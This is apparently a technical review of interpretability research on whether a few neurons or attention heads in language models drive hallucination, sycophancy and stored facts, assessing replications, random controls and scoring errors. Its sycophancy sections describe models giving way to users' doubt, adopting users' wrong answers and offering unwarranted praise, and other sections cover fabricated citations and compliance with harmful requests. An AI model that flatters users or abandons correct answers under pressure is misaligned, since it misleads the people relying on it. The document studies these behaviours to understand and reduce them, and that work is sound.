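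A more careful procedure can produce stable lists. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predict errors in each part of an academic reference. They added a small L2 term to the L1 penalty, refitted the classifier on 20 random half-samples and kept only neurons that it selected in more than 60 percent of them. Of the model's roughly 1.77 million neurons, this left 224 for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs (the identifying codes of publications). When they shuffled the labels, no neuron passed the threshold. This deals with the objection that the list depends on the sample, but predicting errors consistently doesn't show that the neurons cause them.

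### Different subjects or different tasks?

If H-neurons reflect a general tendency to hallucinate, a classifier trained on trivia should also work in other fields. Vaddi and Vaddi tested this on five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, training a classifier in each of six fields and testing it in all six. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the field a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in the others, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons.

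But the six fields also use different tasks. In the general field, the model answers trivia questions from TriviaQA. In law, it picks which of five legal holdings fits a case, and in science it answers multiple-choice questions written for schoolchildren. In finance, it labels the sentiment of a sentence as positive, negative or neutral. In the moral field, it judges an action, and in programming it decides whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Vaddi and Vaddi count every wrong answer as a hallucination.

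Most of these errors are not hallucinations in the ordinary sense. A model that labels a sentence about a company's profits as neutral, when annotators labeled it positive, has misjudged the sentence but has not made up a fact. This might count as intrinsic hallucination, since the answer conflicts with text in the prompt, but a disputed moral verdict or an overlooked bug does not fit even that definition well. So the low average mostly shows that neurons that predict one type of error do not predict all the others, and there was little reason to expect they would.

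Tasks with fixed answers cause another difficulty. Suppose a model calls too much code vulnerable, so that most of its programming errors are "yes" answers. A neuron that tracks "yes" will then predict errors. If most of the model's errors on moral questions are "no" answers, the same neuron will predict correct answers there. This could explain the scores far below 0.5, which suggest that neurons that predict hallucination in one field predict correct answers in the other. For example, Vaddi and Vaddi got 0.210 when they applied the programming classifier of Nemotron-Mini-4B to moral questions. That score comes from only 66 answers, and some of their test sets have as few as 26.

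The exception to the pattern is that classifiers trained on law did fairly well on science (0.698) and vice versa (0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields need structured logical reasoning. The type of task could also explain the exception, since law and science are the only two of the six fields with multiple-choice questions.

Cavus and colleagues tested classifiers across different subjects but on nearly the same task, since TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open all consist of short factual questions with free-form answers. Their trivia classifier had an AUROC of 0.868 on BioASQ, higher than on trivia, and 0.721 on NQ-Open. The biomedical classifier transferred less well, with 0.626 on trivia and 0.646 on NQ-Open. Its yes-or-no decisions there were no better than guessing, so anyone applying such a detector to new material would at least have to recalibrate its threshold.

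Vankadaru and colleagues made the reverse comparison, with one subject and several tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B, detectors trained on one of two sets of medical exam questions and tested on the other scored 0.76 and 0.82. Scores fell to between 0.54 and 0.63 when detectors were trained on exam questions and tested on expert-labeled questions about medical research papers, or vice versa. These detectors use a whole layer instead of a short list of neurons, but their results suggest that changing the task lowers scores more than changing the subject.

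Even among clear fabrications, a signal that detects one kind may not detect others. Chen and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-32B to detect invented titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs. Each probe scored 0.81 to 0.92 on its own part of the reference but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the other parts. All the references were in computer science, so differences in subject don't explain the gap. However, each probe learned from only one kind of text, and the tokens of a year have little in common with those of a surname, so a probe could fail to transfer even if the errors had a common cause.

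### Setting the neurons to zero

The original scaling experiment had no control using randomly chosen neurons, but several of the new studies include one. The table gives results with the selected neurons set to zero, which is the relevant setting for trying to reduce hallucination.

| Study, model and measure | Unmodified | Selected neurons at zero | Random neurons at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavus and colleagues, Gemma 3 4B: correct answers on TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 48.2% |
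| Cavus and colleagues, MedGemma 4B: correct answers on BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 50.4% |
| Nguyen, Gemma 3 4B: compliance with misleading passages | 66.0% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B: correct titles | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B: correct venues | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |

Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-neurons control behavior more than random neurons do, but their results give this little support. On TriviaQA, suppressing the H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of five questions out of 500. Their significance test (p < 0.001) compares H-neuron suppression with the unmodified model, not with random-neuron suppression. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the H-neurons lowered it.

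Removing the "hallucination neurons" made the answers slightly worse, and so did doubling their activations. This would be a serious problem for a claim that the neurons insert false facts. It is less of a problem for the over-compliance hypothesis, which allows for more refusals when the neurons are removed. But the scoring counts refusals as errors, so the experiment cannot distinguish more refusals from damage to the model. The selected sets may also have included neurons with negative weights, which are supposed to contribute to true answers.

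Two other studies found almost no effect on accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled the neurons for each field in three models, with 200 questions per field. Setting the neurons to zero changed the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, and tripling them changed it by even less. Their version of the CETT score keeps the sign of the activation and doesn't divide by the layer's output, so their neurons are not strictly the same kind as the original ones. Vankadaru and colleagues compared selected targets with random ones in four models on four datasets and found no significant difference in any of the 16 combinations. They intervened at a single layer, and some of their test sets contained fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to reveal a small effect.

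Nguyen did find an effect when measuring compliance instead of accuracy. The test again used FaithEval questions, which come with passages that support a wrong answer, but Nguyen's prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge where the passage conflicted with established knowledge. This removes the main objection to the original test, because a model that follows the passage is now disobeying its instructions. Compliance rose 6.3 points, from 64.2 percent with α at 0 to 70.5 percent with α at 3. For eight sets of 38 random neurons, compliance stayed at about 66 percent as α changed.

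*Week 2*, one of the progress reports on the site, also reports a rise of 4.8 points on questions with false premises, while random controls again stayed flat. Together these results are the best evidence so far that H-neurons affect compliance in particular. But the effect is small, and most of it comes from amplifying the neurons. According to *Gemma 3 4B Results Ledger*, a later summary, 4.5 of the 6.3 points on FaithEval lie between α = 1 and α = 3. The other 1.8 lie between α = 0, which sets the neurons to zero, and α = 1.

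The comparison with random neurons is also inconclusive. In the worked example, the L1 penalty favored neuron B because its scores were larger, so it needed a smaller weight. Unless researchers first rescale all the scores, the method tends to select neurons that contribute a lot. Most random neurons contribute very little, so tripling their contribution has almost no effect. A fairer control would use neurons that contribute as much as the H-neurons on the same answers but do not predict errors.

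Of the 1,000 questions on FaithEval, the model followed the passage on 600 at every value of α and resisted it at every value on 262. The other 138 answers changed with α, with 94 moving toward the passage and 32 moving away from it. This is about what one would expect from a small push, because slightly shifting the margin between two answers changes the answer only where the margin was already narrow, as in the toy model of 18−12. Even tripling the neurons' activations left most answers unchanged, so the neurons are not a switch for compliance.

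The H-neurons' ability to detect false answers does not by itself explain their effect on compliance. Nguyen also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. *Week 4* reports that these features detected false answers as well as the H-neurons did (AUROC 0.848 against 0.843), but amplifying them barely changed compliance.

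The citation study tested the largest model and reported the largest benefit. Zeroing the title neurons raised Qwen2.5-32B's title accuracy by 6.5 points, and zeroing the author neurons raised its author accuracy by 6.2 points. Accuracy fell by 2 points for years and 6 points for venues, and hardly changed for DOIs. Each condition covers only about 100 references, so the gain for titles is six or seven references and could easily be chance. The random control also suggests that the measurements are noisy. Zeroing at most a few hundred random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered title accuracy by 16 points, although random neurons had almost no effect in Nguyen's experiment or in Vaddi and Vaddi's.

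Amplifying the neurons by a factor of four in that model reduced correct titles from 76.3 to 4.7 percent. But correct authors also fell to zero and correct DOIs to 2.4 percent, which looks more like general damage than an increase in one kind of error. Chen and colleagues checked that the output kept its required format, but did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

### Errors in scoring the answers

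Some apparent effects of scaling came from how a program or a judge scored the answers. Nguyen found one case with a second FaithEval prompt, which asks for the exact text of an answer, while the scoring program looked for the letter of an option. Amplified models increasingly wrote the answer without its letter. The number of replies the program could not read grew from 9 to 150, and it counted them as failures to follow the passage. Nguyen matched 140 of those replies to options by their text, which raised measured compliance at α = 3 from 63.6 to 72.1 percent and showed that compliance had risen with amplification, not fallen.

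The test with harmful requests had a different fault. Replies often opened with a long disclaimer before complying, and a 256-token limit cut many of them off before they reached the compliant part, so the judge counted them as refusals. Amplifying the neurons shortened the disclaimers, so more replies began to comply within the limit, and the measured compliance rate rose even where the model would have complied anyway. Under this limit, which Nguyen says the original study also used, harmful compliance rose by 6.2 points between α = 0 and α = 3. With a 5,000-token limit, it rose by 3.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 7.2).

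The interval includes 6.2 as well as zero, so Nguyen's initial conclusion that the original result was falsified goes too far. In a later analysis of the same replies, one scoring scheme gave a clear rise of 2.3 points per unit of α, while a stricter one gave a rise of 0.5, which was not distinguishable from zero. The only control under the stricter scheme was a single set of random neurons. The most surprising part of the original claim, that H-neurons affect compliance with harmful requests, therefore remains unresolved.

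Nguyen averaged each neuron's contribution over whole responses and found that 36 of the 38 neurons tracked the length of the response more closely than its truth. A detector that scans complete replies could therefore flag long ones. The finding does not apply directly to the original classifier, which concentrates on the answer tokens.

### What replicates and what does not

The detection claim replicates for short factual questions, with almost exactly the original accuracy in the same model and some transfer to new subjects. The claim does not extend to errors in general, and a detector would need recalibrating for each new use. The specific set of neurons does not replicate, since their number and identity change with the sample, the penalty and the prompt. In the medical models, a few hundred random neurons worked nearly as well as selected ones.

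One researcher, Nguyen, replicated the effect on compliance with misleading passages and false premises in one small model. Neither Nguyen nor Cavus and colleagues had yet checked whether scaling the neurons also harms the model's general abilities.

The over-compliance hypothesis predicts that suppressing H-neurons makes a model hallucinate less on ordinary questions, but no one has shown this. To test it, a researcher would ask open-ended questions, lower α from 1 to 0, and count correct, false, and declined answers separately. Most of the follow-up experiments offered a fixed set of answers, required an entry in every field of a reference, or counted a refusal as an error, so they could not have detected a shift from false answers to declined ones.

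Independent tests on larger models are also lacking. All the follow-ups except the citation study used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none repeated the original experiments on the 70-billion-parameter Llama or on a model close to today's best. Scaling the neurons had a weaker effect in the original study's larger models, so the results for Gemma 3 4B may overstate what the same method would achieve in larger models.

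## Is sycophancy controlled by a few neurons or attention heads?

Gao and colleagues tested the H-neurons for sycophancy only by pushing back on the model's answers ("Are you sure?"). Other researchers have looked directly for the components behind sycophancy, some in the feed-forward layers and others among the attention heads. Their results seem to conflict, partly because they studied different kinds of sycophancy.

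### Praise, stated opinions and doubt

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, list four kinds from earlier research. (They are a different group from the one that studied invented citations.) A model can slant its feedback on a user's work, adopt a wrong answer that the user states, abandon a correct answer when the user merely doubts it, or copy a user's mistake into its own reply. Praise is a further distinction. The kinds that matter most here look like this in the earlier arithmetic example:

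| Kind | What the user writes | Sycophantic reply |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "What is 18−12?" | "What a brilliant question! It is 6." |
| Agreement with a stated opinion | "I believe 18−12 = 5. What do you think?" | "5" |
| Giving way to doubt | "Are you sure?", after the model answers 6 | An apology and a different number |
| Giving way to doubt with a named alternative | "Are you sure? I think it's 5", after the model answers 6 | An apology and "5" |

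Vennemeyer and colleagues provide the best evidence that praise is separate from agreement. They computed a direction for each behavior in the residual stream of Qwen3-30B and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The praise direction had a similarity below 0.2 with the agreement directions in every layer. Adding the praise direction made the model praise users more often but hardly changed which answers it gave. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction made the model accept more false claims without making it praise users.

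They also argue that agreeing with a false claim is separate from agreeing with a true one. The two directions are almost identical in the early layers (a similarity of 0.99) and nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). Their main steering experiment gives this second separation less support, because a single direction for agreeing with the user would produce the same pattern. Before steering, the model agreed with all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so agreement with true claims couldn't rise and agreement with false ones could barely fall. Adding a single direction would therefore raise agreement only with false claims, and subtracting it would lower agreement almost only with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues found this pattern when they added the direction for sycophantic agreement and subtracted the one for genuine agreement. They report that the separation also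 holds on harder tests, where these limits may matter less.

Researchers looking for neurons and heads that control sycophancy have mostly studied agreement. But Vennemeyer and colleagues note in later work that unwarranted praise is among the behaviors experts most consistently recognize as sycophantic.

Language models often agree with users' stated opinions, and it is easy to get them to do so. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models multiple-choice questions together with a randomly chosen wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. The models chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, a figure that includes questions they could not have answered anyway. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or an expert made little difference, changing the rate by at most 4.4 points in any model. "I believe" produced more agreement than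 "They believe".

Models differ widely in how often they give way to plain doubt. Chen and colleagues tested each model only on questions it still answered correctly after they rearranged the options. Llama-3.1-8B gave way to doubt 38.6 percent of the time, compared with 32.8 percent for a stated opinion. Mistral-7B gave way to doubt 10.7 percent of the time and Gemma-2-9B only 0.8 percent, the lowest rate for either model in any condition. A single sycophancy score would hide these differences, and a search for a single set of sycophancy neurons might miss them too.

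### Training 3 percent of the units

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) report that they reduced sycophancy in two Gemma 2 models by fine-tuning only about 3 percent of the "MLP neurons". They first trained a probe to recognize sycophantic replies from the features of sparse autoencoders in several layers. They then converted the probe's weights into one weight for each coordinate of a feed-forward layer's input vector, and selected the coordinates with the largest weights. Finally, they trained the model on non-sycophantic replies, updating only the weights associated with those coordinates.

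Each "neuron" that O'Brien and colleagues selected is a coordinate of the residual stream (apart from some rescaling), not a neuron in the sense introduced earlier. A neuron in that sense has one row in W_gate, one row in W_up and one column in W_down. For each selected index i, O'Brien and colleagues instead trained column i of W_gate and W_up and row i of W_down. Column i determines how every neuron in the layer uses coordinate i of the input, and row i determines how much every neuron adds to coordinate i of the output. Training them changes the weights of all the hidden neurons in the layer, so the study doesn't show that 3 percent of hidden neurons control any behavior.

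The effects of the training were mixed. Three of the tests ask how often the model prefers a reply that matches the user's views to a neutral one:

| Subject of the questions | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing (NLP) | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

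O'Brien and colleagues write that the preference for sycophantic replies fell on all three, but their figures show that it rose on politics in both models. The two large improvements in the 2B model are also ambiguous, because a model could score 50 percent either by judging each question independently of the user or by choosing between two replies at random. On a separate benchmark, after training, both models mirrored the user's position less but accepted more delusional statements.

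O'Brien and colleagues did not compare their method with training a random 3 percent of the coordinates. The closest comparison is a variant that selected the coordinates with a probe on the raw activations. They report that this probe's largest weights differ strongly from those of the main method's probe, but in the 2B model the variant scored 50.3 percent on NLP, 54.0 percent on philosophy and 86.4 percent on politics, close to the main method on each. If two quite different selections have nearly the same effect, the selection probably doesn't matter much.

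Even a successful random control would not show what causes sycophancy, because training can correct an error using parts of the network that did not produce it. In the toy model of 18−12, neuron N causes the wrong answer by adding four points to the margin for "5". Suppose that another neuron, M, is active on the same prompt but has no effect on the choice between 5 and 6. Fine-tuning M alone could change its output vector so that it subtracts three points from the margin. The model would then answer 6, even though N still adds four points for "5". So fine-tuning shows that the trained weights can change the behavior, which is an even weaker claim than that the existing activations control it.

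### Neurons for second-guessing

In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) studied actual hidden neurons and intervened on them without training. They selected neurons by how much each one changes the model's choice between "No" and "Yes" as the start of its reply.

Their score has two factors. A transformer scores each possible next token by comparing the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token. Subtracting the vector for "Yes" from the vector for "No" gives a direction d along which the stream favors "No". Since neuron n adds its activation times a fixed vector wₙ, each unit of its activation changes the margin for "No" by

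cₙ = d · wₙ

which Liu and colleagues call its coupling. The other factor, Δaₙ, is the change in the neuron's activation between a prompt with a true premise and a prompt with a false one. The score is the product:

score = cₙ × Δaₙ

For example, a neuron with a coupling of 0.5 whose activation rises by 4 adds 2 points to the margin for "No". One with a coupling of 0.01 adds only 0.4, even if its activation rises by 40. This measure improves on CETT, the score behind the H-neurons, because it depends on the direction of a neuron's output as well as its size. But it covers only the neuron's direct effect on the model's output, not its effects through later layers.

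In the most striking result, Liu and colleagues set 20 of the roughly 147,000 feed-forward neurons in Qwen3.5-2B to zero. They tested the model by replying to its correct answers with "Are you sure? I think" followed by a wrong answer. The unmodified model gave up its correct answer on 11 of 30 questions (36.7 percent), and the modified model on none. With only 30 questions, the modified model's true rate could still be as high as 10 percent, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

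The neurons also support useful behavior. Liu and colleagues gave the model 200 prompts that each contained a common misconception. The model normally corrected 51.5 percent of them, but it corrected none when ten of the neurons were set to zero. To explain both results, they propose that the neurons make the model second-guess claims made in the conversation. This would lead it to correct a user who opens with a false claim, and also to give way when a user challenges a correct answer.

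A simpler explanation is that the ablation just made the model more likely to start with "Yes", which would not be surprising because the neurons were selected by their effect on "No" against "Yes". After the ablation, the model answered challenges with replies such as "Yes, I am absolutely sure". When asked to confirm that London is the capital of France, it also began with "Yes", but then said that the capital is Paris. One could test the two explanations by asking the model whether it wants to change its answer, so that "Yes" means giving way. Ablation should still make the model hold firm if the second-guessing account is right, but make it give way if the simpler one is. The London example also suggests that the model had not lost its knowledge, so a correction rate of zero may overstate the damage.

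Doubling the activations of the ten neurons raised the 2B model's correction rate from 52 to 88 percent. All 200 prompts contained a falsehood, so a model that answered "No" to every prompt would have scored even higher. If the second-guessing account is right, doubling the activations should also make the model abandon correct answers more often when a user challenges them.

The larger Qwen3-4B was harder to change. Setting 50 neurons to zero reduced how often it gave way from 60 to 16.7 percent, but it still hedged where the smaller model had become blunt. Liu and colleagues conclude that the behavior involves more of the network in the larger model. Even in the 2B model, the neurons interact, although the score assumes they act separately. In a test with 16 prompts, removing either of two important neurons alone changed one or two replies, but removing both changed five.

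The main text reports random-neuron controls for another behavior but not for sycophancy. Ablating 20 random neurons out of 147,000 would probably have done little, so I doubt this gap overturns the result. The name "sycophancy neurons" is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt pair, some of which changed the facts and some the social pressure, and each selected 30 to 35 of the same 50 neurons. They infer that the neurons help check facts under pressure and don't only respond to social pressure. A developer who removed them to reduce sycophancy would therefore also make the model correct people less often.

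### Heads that carry a stated opinion

Since only attention moves information between tokens, some attention heads must carry the user's stated opinion to the position where the answer begins. Wang and colleagues had already found roughly which layers the opinion takes effect in. They converted the residual stream at each layer into answer scores to see which option the model would choose if it stopped there. In Llama-3.1-8B, the preference for the user's answer emerged at around layers 16 to 19 of 32, but this does not identify the components responsible.

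Chen and colleagues looked for individual heads by activation patching. The obvious design is to run the same question with and without the opinion, copy one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, and see whether the correct answer returns. But this would also pick out every head that helps produce the final answer, because those heads do something different whenever the answer changes, for whatever reason. To separate the two groups, Chen and colleagues used three versions of each question:

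| Version | What changes | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | D, helium (correct) |
| Deceptive | The user adds "I believe the answer is (B)" | B, hydrogen (wrong) |
| Label-swapped | No opinion, but helium now has the letter B and hydrogen the letter D | B, helium (correct) |

The answer changes from D to B in both altered versions, but only the deceptive one contains an opinion. A head that helps retrieve the answer should therefore matter in both, while a head that carries the opinion should matter only in the deceptive version.

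The researchers measured how much of the original preference each patch restored:

share restored = (margin after patching − margin before patching) / (plain margin − margin before patching)

The margin is the score of D minus the score of B. Suppose it is +4 in the plain version and −2 in the deceptive one, and patching a head raises the deceptive version's margin to +1. The patch has then restored (1 + 2) / (4 + 2), or half, of the preference.

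Chen and colleagues first patched the whole residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the label-swapped version had almost no effect before layer 17, but patching the deceptive version began to have an effect around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last token several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

The individual heads divide in the same way. After layer 16, heads with a large effect in one version also tended to have a large effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85), as expected of heads that retrieve answers. Among earlier heads the correlation was only 0.26, and some, which Chen and colleagues call "opinion heads", had a large effect only when the user stated an opinion. In the deceptive version, probes could read the user's answer from these heads' output but could not reliably read the correct answer.

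They then tested whether the heads respond to the opinion itself or to the letter "B". Eight of the ten strongest heads were the same on TriviaQA questions, which have no lettered options. Eight of ten were also the same when the user described the answer without naming it, for example as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars". The heads apparently carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, which later heads resolve. Copying an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original question's wrong answer only about a fifth as much as copying an answer-retrieval head's output did.

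Interventions on these heads had large effects, though the number of heads varied by model:

| Model | Questions still answered sycophantically after patching | Largest gain in accuracy under a wrong opinion from ablating one head | Largest loss of ordinary accuracy from ablating one head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% (4 heads) | 44 points | 6 points |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% (10 heads) | 16.0 points | 4.9 points |
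| Gemma-2-9B | 23.0% (10 heads), 13.1% (20 heads) | 17.8 points | 5.3 points |

The rate was 100 percent before patching because the test included only questions on which the opinion changed the model's answer. Patching is a cleaner experiment than ablation because it replaces only what the opinion changed in a head's output, while ablation removes everything the head does. However, ablation doesn't need a second run without the opinion.

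This is the strongest evidence discussed here that any kind of sycophancy is localized. The label-swapped control rules out the most likely alternative explanation, and the same heads appear under several formats. But the claim is more modest than those in the neuron studies. Ten heads are about 1 percent of the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B, roughly a hundred times the share of neurons that Gao and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B, and each head is much larger than a neuron. The experiments did not test individual feed-forward neurons, which may also contribute.

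The heads also do not seem to be specific to deference. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same as in the tuned model, although their average effect was less than half as large (0.051 against 0.116). Tuning had left the answer-retrieval heads almost unchanged. So pre-training already produces heads that carry a suggested answer forward, and later training makes them stronger. This is better evidence of an origin in pre-training than there is for the H-neurons, because it comes from interventions on the base model. But it also suggests that the heads would carry a correct hint just as well. The researchers measured accuracy only with no opinion and with a wrong one, so it remains unknown how much ablation would reduce accuracy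 when the user is right.

### When the user only expresses doubt

When a user asks "Are you sure?" without suggesting another answer, the heads that matter are mostly different from the opinion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between a head's effect under this kind of pushback and its effect when the user proposes a specific answer was 0.27. The two lists of the ten strongest early heads had four in common, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Several of the heads specific to pushback carry the model's original correct answer, and restoring their earlier output brings that answer back. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the original answer. Mistral-7B showed a similar division, while Gemma-2-9B gave in too rarely to analyze, with only 12 usable cases.

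The H-neuron study tested only one kind of sycophancy, in which a model gives in when a user pushes back without offering another answer. Even a strong result on that test would be poor evidence about agreement with users' stated opinions, and weaker evidence still about praise.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of pushback in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, using questions about common misconceptions. They trained probes to distinguish cases where the model abandoned a correct answer from cases where it kept one. In Gemma, the probes reached 99.6 percent accuracy in the residual stream and 97.3 percent in the feed-forward layers. Among attention heads, only a few in the middle layers gave high accuracy.

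They then steered the model along the directions that the probes had learned. The table shows the accuracy of the model's second answer, after the user's challenge:

| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 48.1% | 48.2% |
| Probe directions in attention heads | 53.6% | 49.3% |
| Random directions in attention heads | 42.7% | 39.0% |
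| Probe directions in feed-forward layers | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Random directions in feed-forward layers | 45.1% | 42.0% |
| Probe directions in the residual stream | 46.9% | 39.0% |

In the feed-forward layers, steering along the directions from a highly accurate probe did worse than steering along random ones in both models. Accurate detection by a probe in these layers is therefore weak evidence that they affect the behavior. The result doesn't rule out a few influential neurons, because Genadi and colleagues steered along a direction in the whole layer's activations and did not scale selected neurons.

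Steering the heads worked better, and the test with random directions showed that the gain did not come from an arbitrary disturbance. The share of correct answers that the model abandoned fell from 40.7 to 34.4 percent in Gemma and from 51.7 to 25.0 percent in Llama. But in Llama, a simple instruction to be truthful produced almost the same accuracy as steering did. The influential heads attended unusually strongly to the words expressing the user's doubt, which fits the idea that they respond to disagreement.

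Responding to disagreement can help a model correct its mistakes. When challenged, Gemma-3-4B changed from a correct to an incorrect answer on 21 percent of all questions, and from an incorrect to a correct answer on another 11 percent. An intervention that made the model ignore all challenges would also prevent those corrections, much as the ablation in Qwen3.5-2B did.

### Evidence for a broader basis

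Most of these experiments use questions with one correct answer. Studies of more open-ended sycophancy have found less concentrated mechanisms. *Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026) compares three hypothesized modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B: agreeing out of warmth, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. It uses 948 situations involving social pressure and induces each mode with a persona prompt. The modes produced similar text but had clearly different activations. Probes also distinguished the modes with 96.7 percent accuracy when the situation alone induced them, so the difference does not come only from the persona prompts' wording.

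Adding eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98 percent of the behavioral shift for approval-seeking, 86 percent for warmth and 40 percent for conflict avoidance. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed the output less than 7 percent as much as erasing the layer did, so the behavior hardly depended on the directions that could produce it. The results for attention heads were similar. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. Ablating the most important warmth heads together had less than 5 percent of the effect of disabling the layer. These results come from one model, and a model playing an agreeable character may work differently from one that is sycophantic by default.

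Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) also describe sycophancy as a disturbance of distributed systems in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They grouped the sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma-2-2B into 270 sets with related functions and compared their activity in sycophantic and normal replies. Activity differed more in sets related to controlling behavior than in sets related to representing facts. This agrees with the finding that models often still have the right information when they abandon a correct answer. The study is weak evidence against a small mechanism, though, because a method that starts by grouping features will describe any behavior in terms of groups.

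*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, separating the parts of Qwen2.5-7B that carry the effect of steering from the parts that produce the signal. It analyzes edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. Steering against a sycophancy direction at layer 20 lowered the model's average sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. The score was 39.4 when the steering could act only through 2,998 selected edges, and 80.0 when those edges were blocked. A random set of edges carried almost none of the effect, which suggests that steering reaches the output through a compact set of edges.

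Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu could not trace the signal along the direction to a small set of edges. Even with 14,656 connected edges, they could reconstruct only 77 percent of it, short of their 85 percent threshold. They also compared runs in which instructions told the model to be sycophantic or not. Replacing only the signal along the direction explained less than a third of the difference in behavior, so most of the instructions' effect lay outside the direction, even though the direction controlled sycophancy effectively.

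These findings are compatible with Llama having a few opinion heads. In a multiple-choice test, the user's opinion is a single answer that must reach the last token, and a handful of heads can carry it there. An open-ended reply can defer to the user over hundreds of tokens, through its tone, its choice of facts and what it leaves out. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their heads carry a user's preferences in extended dialogue. Ablating the heads in such dialogue and scoring praise separately from agreement would show how much of sycophancy they account for.

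## What happened to earlier claims about neurons for facts and toxicity?

Most studies of hallucination and sycophancy neurons are less than a year old, but two older claims of the same kind have had more scrutiny. One was that a handful of neurons store each fact a model knows. The other was that a common form of safety training works by reducing the activity of a small set of toxic neurons. Later researchers confirmed that such neurons can have effects, but found that they explained much less than the claims suggested.

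### Four neurons per fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early Google model that fills in blanks. BERT has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. Given a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scored each neuron by raising its activation from zero to its normal value z and adding up the changes in the probability P of the right answer:

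score = z ∫₀¹ P′(αz) dα = P(z) − P(0)

Here P′ is the slope of P as the activation changes. The score equals the right-hand side, which is how far the probability falls when one neuron is set to zero. If zeroing a neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" from 0.6 to 0.5, its score is 0.1.

To exclude neurons that respond to a particular wording, Dai and colleagues kept only those that scored highly on most of about nine versions of the same prompt. They adjusted the required share of versions until the average was between two and five neurons per fact, and ended up with 4.13. So the figure of about four neurons per fact, like the number of H-neurons, depends partly on the method's settings.

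Setting these knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. For neurons chosen only because they were very active, the changes were under 2 percent. But the researchers had selected the knowledge neurons by the effect of zeroing them, so the 29 percent fall is largely a result of how they were selected.

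Their other evidence is more independent. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, shared almost no neurons. The neurons were also much more active on web sentences with both halves of a fact than on sentences with only its subject. When the researchers tried to replace a fact by rewriting the output vectors of about four neurons, BERT gave the new answer 34.4 percent of the time, but it never did when they made the same edit to random neurons.

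A 29 percent fall would take the probability of "Dublin" from 0.6 to about 0.43, and it could easily remain the most likely answer. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made this weakness one of their main objections in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* They cite tests on two later models in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66 and 47.86 percent of the time.

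Researchers also used the method to look for the neurons that make BERT choose "these" or "this" before a noun. They found one neuron for plural words and another for singular words, so grammar seemed to be about as localized as facts. Zeroing the plural neuron also made other plural words, such as "several" and "both", less likely, even though the search had used only "this", "that", "these" and "those". But editing the neurons changed BERT's choice in at most 5.2 percent of sentences.

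Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that can precede a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often precedes a plural one. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use and that the rest of the model determines the final output.

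*Darkness Visible* (2026) also re-ran the original method on a small scale and found that some of the same neurons scored highly for unrelated facts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 on at least 16 of 20 prompts, although the prompts had answers as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 points. The re-run covered only one layer, and Dai and colleagues had found little overlap between unrelated facts in BERT, so the result may not hold for other models. It does show that neurons with a general influence on the output can score highly.

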